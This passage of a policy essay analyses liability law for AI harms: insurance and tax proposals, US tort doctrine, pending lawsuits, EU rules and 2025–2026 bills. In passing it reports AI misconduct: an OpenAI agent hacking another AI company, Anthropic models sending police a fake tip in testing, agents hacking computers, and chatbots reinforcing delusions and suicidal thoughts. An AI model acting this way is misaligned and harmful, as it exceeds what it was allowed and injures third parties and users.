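His alternative is a state insurance programme. Developers would have to join if they train models using more than a certain amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of their algorithms. They would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the losses from a disaster. A government agency would put a value on various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely they are. A developer could train a new frontier model only if it had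 taken part in the latest survey.

If the agency valued a disaster at $1 trillion and the experts put its chance at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million. The developer's expected cost would be the same under Weil's plan, but here it pays for certain and in advance. The fee therefore works without a warning accident, and a start-up that can't raise the money can't train the model. Trout acknowledges that the government would itself be judgment-proof in an existential disaster, so for risks of that kind the programme amounts to a tax.

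Weil objects to taxing AI risk because there is no good unit to tax. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Trout's plan is open to this objection, since he recommends basing the fee on computing power. He criticizes the government's past fees on nuclear plants because they depended on power output and gave operators no reason to take more care after choosing a design. His own fee would have much the same fault unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards.

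Trout would spend the revenue partly on safety research, which developers tend to underfund. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with more contributors. This method is called quadratic financing. Under its standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. The government would add nothing if a single developer gave $4 million. Weil agrees that liability alone won't fix the shortage of safety research.

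### Paying experts to be honest

Nobody can check an estimate of 1 in 10,000 against a record of past catastrophes, so Trout can't simply pay experts for being right. He would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

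score = log (actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

Suppose the survey asks whether the risk is above or below 1 in 10,000. The experts predict that 20% of them will say "above", but 30% do. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.41 for everyone who said "above" and −0.13 for everyone who said "below". Prelec's full rule also rewards accurate predictions.

The rule encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will expect more colleagues to share that view than an expert who believes it is low would. She will therefore think the group is underestimating how common her view is, so she expects her honest answer to score best.

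This reasoning holds only if she expects most of the others to be honest too. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, because a high estimate raises their fees. Trout suggests offering larger rewards for the survey, making independent experts a large majority of those surveyed, and ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The last measure could create the opposite bias, since a developer might exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees.

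The experts could also agree on their answers in advance, so Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. He would ban participants from running their own surveys shortly beforehand, because the method depends on people predicting others' answers from what they privately know. He accepts that the method needs more testing. The experts may also all be honest and still be wrong, which no payment can prevent.

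### Should tort law lead or fill the gaps?

Weil and Trout both want to put a price on catastrophic risk. Others argue that the government should instead reduce it mainly through safety rules. According to Weil's summary, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, gave tort law an important but secondary role, filling gaps until proper regulation arrived. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms or keep up with the technology, and worried that developers might misjudge the risk and carry on regardless. They also feared that strict liability would hinder innovation, and suggested the nuclear industry's capped liability as a possible model.

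Weil replies that a regulator can order only the precautions it knows about, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. A developer that must pay for the risk has a reason to look for better precautions, or to wait until they exist. Legislators could announce the liability rules early, so developers wouldn't have to wait for years of court decisions. If AI brings wide public benefits, he would subsidize those directly instead of letting developers impose risks on others. He rejects the nuclear model because a liability cap would free developers from paying for the extreme risks he most wants them to consider.

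Weil leaves some work for regulators. He thinks lawsuits would do little to restrain governments that build their own AI, or foreign developers with no assets in the country. Lawsuits also can't address indirect harm, as when one company's open release leads a rival to rush out a dangerous model. He would even accept a licensing system in which the regulator decides how much insurance a model needs, instead of just approving or banning it.

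Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's claim that courts can't question the decision to release a model under negligence law. Courts have held that some drugs are too dangerous to sell at all, and he sees no reason they couldn't rule the same way on an AI system. He also argues that strict liability works badly for the largest harms, much as it gave the payments firm no reason to install its transfer limit. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The disaster would do $5 trillion of damage if the developer chose the cheaper way, and $1 trillion if it chose the other. Only negligence liability gives the developer a reason to choose the less damaging way.

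Weil's punitive damages would in principle correct this, because they would reflect the expected loss, which is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one. But if the chance of a payable accident is 10%, the awards would have to be ten times as large, $100 billion and $500 billion, which the developer may be unable to pay. His method works best for very unlikely catastrophes, and someone needs the power to stop a developer from taking a 1% chance of one.

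### Reasons not to look for danger

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that tort law was the better starting point. By 2026 he considered regulating AI before harm occurs urgent, because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging. One of his main reasons was that liability can discourage developers from investigating dangers and telling anyone about them.

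A company that tests its model and finds a danger creates evidence for future plaintiffs. The results may help them prove what caused an injury and show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Other industries have this problem too, but society depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover what their products can do. A company that wants to avoid leaving evidence could even prefer an open-weight release, since victims would find it harder to prove which model an attacker had used.

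Weil's proposal could make the problem worse. An internal report that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would support a $1 billion award. Without the report, the plaintiffs might be able to prove only a 1 in 1 million chance, which would reduce the award to $10 million. Weil would hold developers to what they should have known as well as what they did know, so refusing to test would be no defence. But the jury would still have to guess what the missing tests would have found.

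*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that a company can make AI safer and reduce its own costs by documenting how it manages risk. Under negligence, good records can help a careful developer show that it acted reasonably, and voluntary standards can influence what a court considers reasonable. Strict liability removes much of that benefit, because the developer has to pay even if the records show it was careful. Under either rule, a developer that has found a serious danger but wants to release the model anyway has a reason to keep poor records.

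Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to look for harms, disclose them, or hire independent investigators. Directors could be personally liable if a company without such investigators causes a catastrophe. He doubts these measures would be enough, partly because a developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose and may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A pending $1 billion punitive award could have this effect on a company worth $500 million.

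He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate the risks before any harm occurs, and to give government officials or independent experts the power to check their work. Developers could then no longer skip testing to avoid creating evidence. The results would also give Weil's juries and Trout's experts a better basis for their estimates.

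## Who pays under the law now in force

The United States has no general statute on who must pay when somebody does harm with an AI model, so victims rely mostly on ordinary tort law. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. A victim has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury. She has to prove all of this even if the person who hurt her can't pay.

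### What negligence law leaves out

Negligence law often gives no claim to people who lose only money, as with the payments firm's victims. The retired people cheated by the swindler also lost only money, so they probably couldn't collect the missing $395,000 from the developer even if it had ignored obvious signs of fraud. Some people who suffer emotional harm have the same problem. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a child drawn into sexualized conversations by a carelessly released model. California filled part of this gap in 2025 with SB 243, which lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

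The same limit could reduce what the developer owes in the $300 billion disaster. Suppose injuries to patients and damage to equipment account for $60 billion of the losses, and lost income for the rest. The developer might owe outsiders only the $60 billion. If it could pay that, it would not be judgment-proof, yet the people and businesses that lost the other $240 billion would still bear that loss. Compulsory liability insurance would not help them. Hospitals and banks that bought the model could sue for breach of contract, but software contracts usually cap what the supplier has to pay.

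The passers-by hurt in the boiler explosion are better placed because they have physical injuries. They can sue the heating company, and under California's AB 316 a defendant can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. But the company has only $200,000. To collect the other $1.8 million, the passers-by would have to prove that the developer was careless, which could require expensive expert analysis of how it trained and tested the model.

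Ramakrishnan would make this easier by borrowing a rule from product liability. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by overriding a pressure alarm, a jury could infer carelessness without further evidence. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. He expects that victims of very bad behaviour could usually find enough evidence anyway, but the cost of finding it lowers the settlements they can get and may stop them from suing.

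### Is an AI model a product?

In a product liability case, the court considers whether the product was defective, and injured bystanders can sue as well as customers. When the alleged defect is in the design, the test is often close to negligence, because many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. California also lets victims win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide, make this kind of argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

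All this assumes that the model is a product. American law traditionally reserves that word for tangible goods, and Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A harmful answer is harder to classify, because the way a company trains its model affects what the model writes.

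If AI systems count as products, some victims can collect from a seller when the maker has no money. Washington State normally protects retailers that did nothing wrong. But a retailer takes on the manufacturer's liability if the court finds it highly probable that the victim couldn't enforce a judgment against any manufacturer. Suppose the heating company had bought its agent from a large equipment dealer, and the start-up that made the agent was bankrupt. The dealer might then owe the passers-by for a defect it didn't create. Washington's rule is already a form of residual liability, although it makes the seller pay in place of the maker, rather than the developer in place of the user.

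Ramakrishnan points out that product liability covers only commercial distribution, so it would not cover harm from a model the developer uses internally, from a stolen model, or from many open-source releases. The hospital that lost $50 million to an attacker with an open-weight model would probably have to prove negligence.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, may influence how courts settle these questions. Its summaries of the law don't bind anyone, but the one it published in 1965 helped spread strict product liability across the country. Geistfeld, who leads the institute's project on civil liability for AI, has doubts about strict liability. Those doubts are his own and not the institute's, but because of them the project probably won't recommend strict liability for everything.

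### When the user commits a crime

When a crime victim sues a developer, the developer will usually argue that the criminal's choice relieves it of responsibility. American courts once accepted this argument readily. Under the modern rule, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because of the risk of such a crime. The rule prevents a hotel that gives guests broken locks from blaming the burglar, and it would also prevent a developer that switched off its fraud monitoring from simply blaming the swindler.

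The victim still has to show that the developer had a duty to act. A person generally has no duty to stop one stranger from hurting another, but the law makes exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Nobody knows yet whether courts will apply the same rule to a company whose chatbot receives such threats. A plaintiff has a simpler argument if the chatbot helped plan the crime, because she can then base her claim on something the company's product did.

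A victim who wins in court may still not be paid in full. In California, each defendant owes only its own share of the damages for losses such as pain or the death of a loved one, though it can owe all of the medical bills and lost earnings. Suppose a family's losses come to $10 million, including $2 million in lost earnings, and the jury puts 75% of the fault on a penniless gunman and 25% on the developer. The developer pays the $2 million and a quarter of the other $8 million, so the family collects $4 million. In 2000, the American Law Institute recommended making a defendant that carelessly failed to protect someone from a particular crime pay the criminal's share too. The family would then collect the whole $10 million.

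### The immunity of gun makers

Gun makers have a protection that AI companies lack. Under the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, victims generally can't sue the makers or sellers of guns for harm done by criminals. They can still sue a seller who supplies a gun to someone he should know is dangerous, or a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns. They can also sue over a defective gun, unless somebody fired it deliberately while committing a crime. In that case, the Act treats the shooter's decision as the only legal cause of the injury, so the judge can't consider whether the maker should have foreseen it.

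Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 got around the Act by suing Remington over its marketing. The gunman was dead, and Remington had gone bankrupt before the case settled in 2022. Its insurers paid the $73 million settlement. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Mexican government's suit against American gun makers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies helped dealers sell guns illegally.

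If AI developers had the same immunity, the swindler's victims could sue only the swindler, who has $5,000. Congress defended the gun law partly by arguing that an industry should not pay for harm that others cause. That argument suits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because the developer of an open-weight model, like a gun maker, can't supervise its product once a customer has it.

### The lawsuits as they stand in December 2026

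Most of the leading cases are against OpenAI. The table shows whom the plaintiffs sued and whether someone poorer might also have owed them money.

| Cases | Defendants | Main claims | Poorer wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* and four related cases | Character.AI and Google | Product liability and negligence | None in *Garcia*, where the user was the person who died |
| Coordinated California cases | OpenAI companies, and in some cases its chief executive, Sam Altman | Product liability and negligence | Usually none, for the same reason |
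| Tumbler Ridge school shooting | OpenAI and Altman | Negligence in not alerting the police | The 18-year-old killer, who is dead |
| Florida State University shooting | OpenAI and its affiliates | ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman | The accused gunman, a student |
| Florida and eight other states | OpenAI | Deceptive claims about safety, and related violations | None |

The *Garcia* case was about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Google as well as Character.AI, and the judge let the claims against Google proceed on the theory that it had supplied part of the product. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and four related cases, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling that the app was a product.

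The question is now before a San Francisco court, which coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough testing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the others. One concerns a 15-year-old boy from Lebanon, whose father is suing in OpenAI's home city. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the litigation was still under way on December 1.

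Some plaintiffs have sued several defendants at once. One complaint names four OpenAI companies and Altman personally, according to Tech Observer. Suing several companies in the group reduces the risk of winning only against one that has few assets. Suing Altman adds a defendant whom limited liability does not protect from claims about his own conduct.

In most of these cases the user was the person harmed, so there was no insolvent wrongdoer. But *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, concerns harm to someone outside the conversation. The bank represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself, and it alleges that ChatGPT had supported his delusion that she was plotting against him. Suing the son's estate would hardly be a substitute for suing OpenAI.

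The Tumbler Ridge cases raise the same problem on a larger scale. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had earlier banned her account over worrying conversations, but she opened another (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The victims say the company should have told the police. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to report her (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

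If the province is right, the victims have unusually strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Courts should judge a company by what it should have noticed as well as what it did notice, so that companies aren't discouraged from monitoring. They would also have to define how serious a threat must be before a company has to report it. Otherwise, companies will report harmless violent fiction to the police.

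OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about local policing, schools and gun laws. The move could also save it a lot of money, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at somewhat under C$500,000 and American courts generally award much more. A California court might apply Canadian law anyway, so keeping the cases there would not guarantee larger awards. On December 5, CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the conversations made public, which will let outsiders judge how clear the warning was.

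After the Florida State University shooting of April 2025, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In another filing over the shooting, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also invokes the constitutional right to free speech, which a widow has replied doesn't protect its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If OpenAI wins on duty or free speech, the victims won't benefit from its ability to pay.

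The state governments avoid many of these difficulties by suing mainly under consumer protection laws. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix explain that in the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, after an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company. OpenAI was running that agent itself, so no poorer user was involved. OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children and keeps improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

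Such suits can be expensive for a company. Fortune notes that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers. But a state can win without showing how much each victim lost, and the money doesn't necessarily go to the victims. In September, Florida also asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). That remedy doesn't depend on OpenAI's ability to pay.

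### Europe's new product liability rules

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes it. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer and is liable for a defect even if it was careful. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that may matter a great deal for AI.

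The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, or if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. The first presumption is close to what Ramakrishnan proposes for America. The company can try to rebut either one. If a defect and a criminal both contributed to the harm, the criminal's part doesn't reduce what the company owes. Under that rule, the family in the $10 million example could have claimed everything the directive covers from the company.

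It covers less than an American lawyer might expect. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses.

| Case | What the directive offers the victims |
|---|---|
| Fraud against retired people | Nothing, because they lost only money |
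| Boiler explosion | The passers-by can claim from the developer if its system was defective |
| Fault in a widely used model | Injured patients can claim, but hospitals, banks and utilities can't |
| Attack with an open-weight model | Nothing for the hospital; injured patients may have a claim if the model was defective and the open-source exemption doesn't apply |

That exemption covers free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model is exempt, but a company that gives one away to attract paying customers may not be. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's free software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects. Someone who substantially modifies a product and markets it becomes liable as a manufacturer, so a tiny firm selling a model with its safeguards removed could owe far more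 than the firm is worth.

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe. If there is neither, they can claim from a company that stores and ships the product. This works well for physical goods such as toasters, but an American developer that serves Europeans over the internet may have no importer or warehouse, and its representative could be a small office with little money. The directive doesn't require any of these companies to carry insurance.

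The directive also doesn't cap companies' liability, so a large enough claim could bankrupt them. It allows national governments to compensate victims through existing or new schemes when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, and says these schemes should preferably not use public revenue. An industry levy would fit that description. But governments don't have to set up a scheme, so a victim in one country might collect in full while a victim of the same defect in another gets nothing.

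The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped some of the people the existing directive leaves out. It was meant to make it easier to prove that someone's careless use or development of AI had caused harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The defrauded pensioners therefore depend on their own country's ordinary negligence law, which may or may not cover financial losses.

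### State safety laws and the missing guarantee of payment

Three American states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. None of these duties requires a developer to hold insurance, post a bond or prove that it could pay for a disaster.

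The fines are also small. Under the RAISE Act, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations, while the disasters the law is meant to prevent include those causing $1 billion of damage. Anthropic, which had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, took in $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million in less than half an hour.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the fines are meant to punish a failure to publish or report, not to pay for a disaster. A developer that kept every promise in its safety plan could still cause $1 billion of damage and owe no fine. Victims would have to sue it under existing tort law. The published plans could help them, since a company that ignored its own plan will find it harder to convince a jury that it was careful. The incident reports may help less, because California exempts them from its public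 records law.

The laws also impose the fewest duties on the developers most likely to be judgment-proof. In California and New York, the main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They would not apply to a start-up that had trained an equally dangerous model with investors' money but had almost no sales.

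## Who would pay under the proposals of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, members of Congress, state legislators and campaign groups have proposed many changes to the law on who pays for harm done with AI. Some would make it easier for victims to sue developers, while others would protect developers from such lawsuits. Few deal with what happens if the defendant can't pay.

### The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules

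The Trump administration argues that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, agrees.

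In March the administration had been more protective of developers. Its National Policy Framework for AI, as summarized by The Fulcrum, opposed holding developers responsible when someone else misuses their tools and urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability. The two positions are compatible if developers pay for malfunctions but not for crimes others commit with their tools. The passers-by hurt in the boiler explosion could then sue the developer, but the retired people could not and would bear the $395,000 that the swindler can't pay.

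Even for malfunctions, it is unclear who would pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on how careful a developer has to be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and whoever deploys the system. The main US hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable.

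On September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ten days later, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. It threatened unspecified consequences, which might persuade a rich developer to pay but could not make a bankrupt one pay. It also gave victims no new right to sue.

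### Bills on AI agents

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants Congress to settle who is liable when AI agents hack other people's computers. After several companies disclosed that their models had done so, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill on September 29. Two days later, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced it. According to Roll Call, the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who commit crimes with an agent.

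Stanciuc describes a different test, under which developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Recklessness, by contrast, usually means knowingly ignoring a serious danger. Suppose a developer leaves out a cheap safeguard because nobody there thought of it, and an attacker uses the model to do $50 million of damage to a hospital. The developer may have acted unreasonably without being reckless, so under a recklessness test the hospital might get nothing from the developer.

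The criminal penalties wouldn't compensate the hospital either. If a court put 70% of the fault on an attacker who had disappeared and each defendant owed only its own share, the hospital would collect $15 million from the developer and bear the other $35 million.

At a Senate hearing the day after Hawley's announcement, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Most Republicans there were closer to Trump's position and worried about falling behind China, so a bill like this may be hard to pass.

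On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). Her proposal is close to what Ohm wants. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents cause harm.

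If the CLAIM Act covered financial losses, the payments firm's victims could seek the whole $10 million from the developer without having to prove it was at fault. But if victims always sued the developer, and it couldn't recover the money from the deployer, even a deployer worth $6 million would have no financial reason to keep its safeguards unless the developer's contract required them. Making the developer pay only what the deployer can't would avoid this problem.

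Rhode Island's S 358, a 2025 bill, would have made developers strictly liable for injuries to people who weren't using the model. A developer could have avoided liability by showing that the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. This makes the bill closer to vicarious liability than to ordinary strict liability, because the developer would have paid for the system's carelessness however careful the developer was. A human engineer who overrode a pressure alarm would normally be careless, so the boiler's victims would have a good claim. But Ramakrishnan's objection to comparing AI systems with human professionals applies here too.

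### A stand-in for an insolvent developer

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) sets out what should happen if a developer can't pay. Hawley introduced it with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in September, and it went to the Judiciary Committee.

The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about its product. The developer would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even when someone misused it in a way the developer could have foreseen. The bill counts financial losses as harm, which would help both the payments firm's victims and the retired people, but the retired people would still have to prove that the model was unreasonably dangerous when a swindler used it.

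A deployer takes on a developer's liability if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. It may also be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, is outside the court's jurisdiction or "cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm".

Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system from a start-up, a defect does $10 million of harm to patients, and the start-up has already closed. The patients could seek the full amount from the hospital. Knowing this, a hospital would have a reason to check a supplier's finances and ask for proof of insurance before buying. But the rule is much less useful when the deployer is poor. If the heating company's supplier were bankrupt, the passers-by could claim $2 million from the heating company, which has only $200,000.

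The bill does not make a solvent developer pay what an insolvent deployer cannot. If the payments agent had no defect and the firm had given it too much access, the developer would owe nothing and the $9 million shortfall would remain. Under Hay and Spier's residual liability, the developer would have to cover that shortfall.

The bill is also unclear about a developer that can pay only part of the damages. The deployer is liable in the developer's place when the developer is "not a party" to the case because of insolvency or a similar obstacle. Suppose the start-up is still in business with $3 million and the patients sue it together with the hospital. The court need not dismiss the claim against the hospital, because the start-up couldn't pay a likely $10 million judgment. But the bill doesn't clearly make the hospital pay the remaining $7 million, so the patients might recover more if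 the start-up had closed before they sued.

Another unclear passage covers cases where both companies contributed to the harm. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which could mean either joint and several liability or several liability alone. In the payments case where the two companies are equally to blame, the developer would pay $9 million under joint and several liability and $5 million under several liability. This assumes that the firm's removal of the transfer limit counts as a substantial modification or intentional misuse. If the developer had offered the limit as an ordinary setting, removing it might count as neither.

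The bill's definition of a deployer covers someone who runs an AI system for personal use. A student who downloads a free model from a bankrupt developer could therefore be liable for a defect she had no way of finding. A court might decline to make her pay, since the bill says only that a court "may" hold a deployer liable. Exempting consumers outright would be safer than relying on that discretion.

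A deployer that pays in the developer's place can seek reimbursement from the developer, but that right is worth little when the deployer is paying because the developer is insolvent.

Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. If they didn't, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them from deploying their systems. This would make them easier to sue but not necessarily easier to collect from, because the bill doesn't require them to keep money in the country and doesn't make the agent pay.

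The bill would also prevent a developer from unreasonably limiting its liability in a contract with a deployer, so a clause capping it at one year's fees might be unenforceable. The bill wouldn't cap liability itself or require insurance. It would apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment even if the harm happened earlier. That may help existing victims, but it can't change how careful anyone was before the law passed, and a developer could face claims that neither it nor its insurer had planned for.

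Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft of the Trump America AI Act also relies on product liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. The bill would override certain state AI rules but let states offer greater protection. With two possible defendants, victims of a small deployer would have a better chance of finding one who can pay, though they would still have to win their case against that defendant.

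### Strict liability for catastrophes

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes the group's model bill for states. The bill would apply only to disasters that cause 100 deaths, serious injuries to 500 people, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of the company's size or revenue. A start-up that trained such a model would be liable even if California's and New York's safety laws exempted it from their main duties.

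If several frontier developers had worked on a model, victims could collect full damages from any of them. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion built on the model of another worth $250 billion and caused $300 billion of harm. Together, the two could in principle pay the victims in full. A developer that paid more than its share could seek contribution from the other, but it would have trouble collecting if the other was already bankrupt.

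Deployers and users would be exempt from this new liability, and developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to them. The institute objects that developers now use contracts to push liability onto small businesses that can do little to test or fix the model. Victims could still sue a careless deployer under existing law, which would give hospitals and utilities a reason to keep backup systems.

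The bill would make the developer of an open-weight model liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by modified versions. The attack on the hospital network did only $50 million of damage, but it might still qualify as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospital could then sue the developer without finding the attacker, though it would still have to prove which model he had used. If he had attacked six years after release, the hospital would have no claim under the bill. The cutoff also gives the developer no reason to consider harm in later years, when people may still be using the model.

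A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability among the parties in a model's value chain. It could make more parties liable than the catastrophe bill would, but it would not guarantee that any of them had enough money to pay.

### Proposals that protect developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its system works and tell professionals about its limits. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or engaged in willful misconduct.

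This is more reasonable for professionals than it would be for most deployers, because many professionals already carry malpractice insurance and can check the system's advice. But suppose an AI system gives a doctor bad advice and a patient suffers $3 million of harm. If the doctor was careless and has only $1 million of insurance and no other money, the patient bears the remaining $2 million. If the doctor reasonably trusted the system, the patient may collect nothing even if the developer was careless, because the doctor was not careless and the bill protects the developer.

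A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage by showing that a private organization approved by the state's attorney general had certified its model. As with the safe harbour for open-weight models, developers would have known what they had to do to avoid liability. But a certifier paid by developers may be reluctant to refuse them. The certifier also wouldn't have to pay if it approved a dangerous model, so the victims of a judgment-proof deployer could not be sure of full compensation. A certifier that also insured the models it approved would have more reason to refuse dangerous ones.

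SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI reportedly backed in 2026, would have exempted frontier developers that had published safety reports from liability for certain "critical harms", including those with at least $1 billion of property damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. In July, Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315.

A threshold like this can let a careless developer owe less for a bigger disaster. If the developer was careless but not reckless, it could owe $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of property damage and nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. A precaution that reduced the damage from $1.1 billion to $900 million could therefore cost the developer $900 million. Limited assets make a developer indifferent to such a precaution, but this rule would give it a reason to avoid one. Price-Anderson also limits what the nuclear industry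 owes, but in return it requires reactor owners to buy insurance and contribute to a pool, whereas SB 3444 required developers to publish reports.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses a similar threshold for the opposite purpose. It imposes strict liability once property damage reaches $1 billion. A careful developer's liability also jumps at that point, but this jump gives the developer a reason to keep an accident below the threshold.

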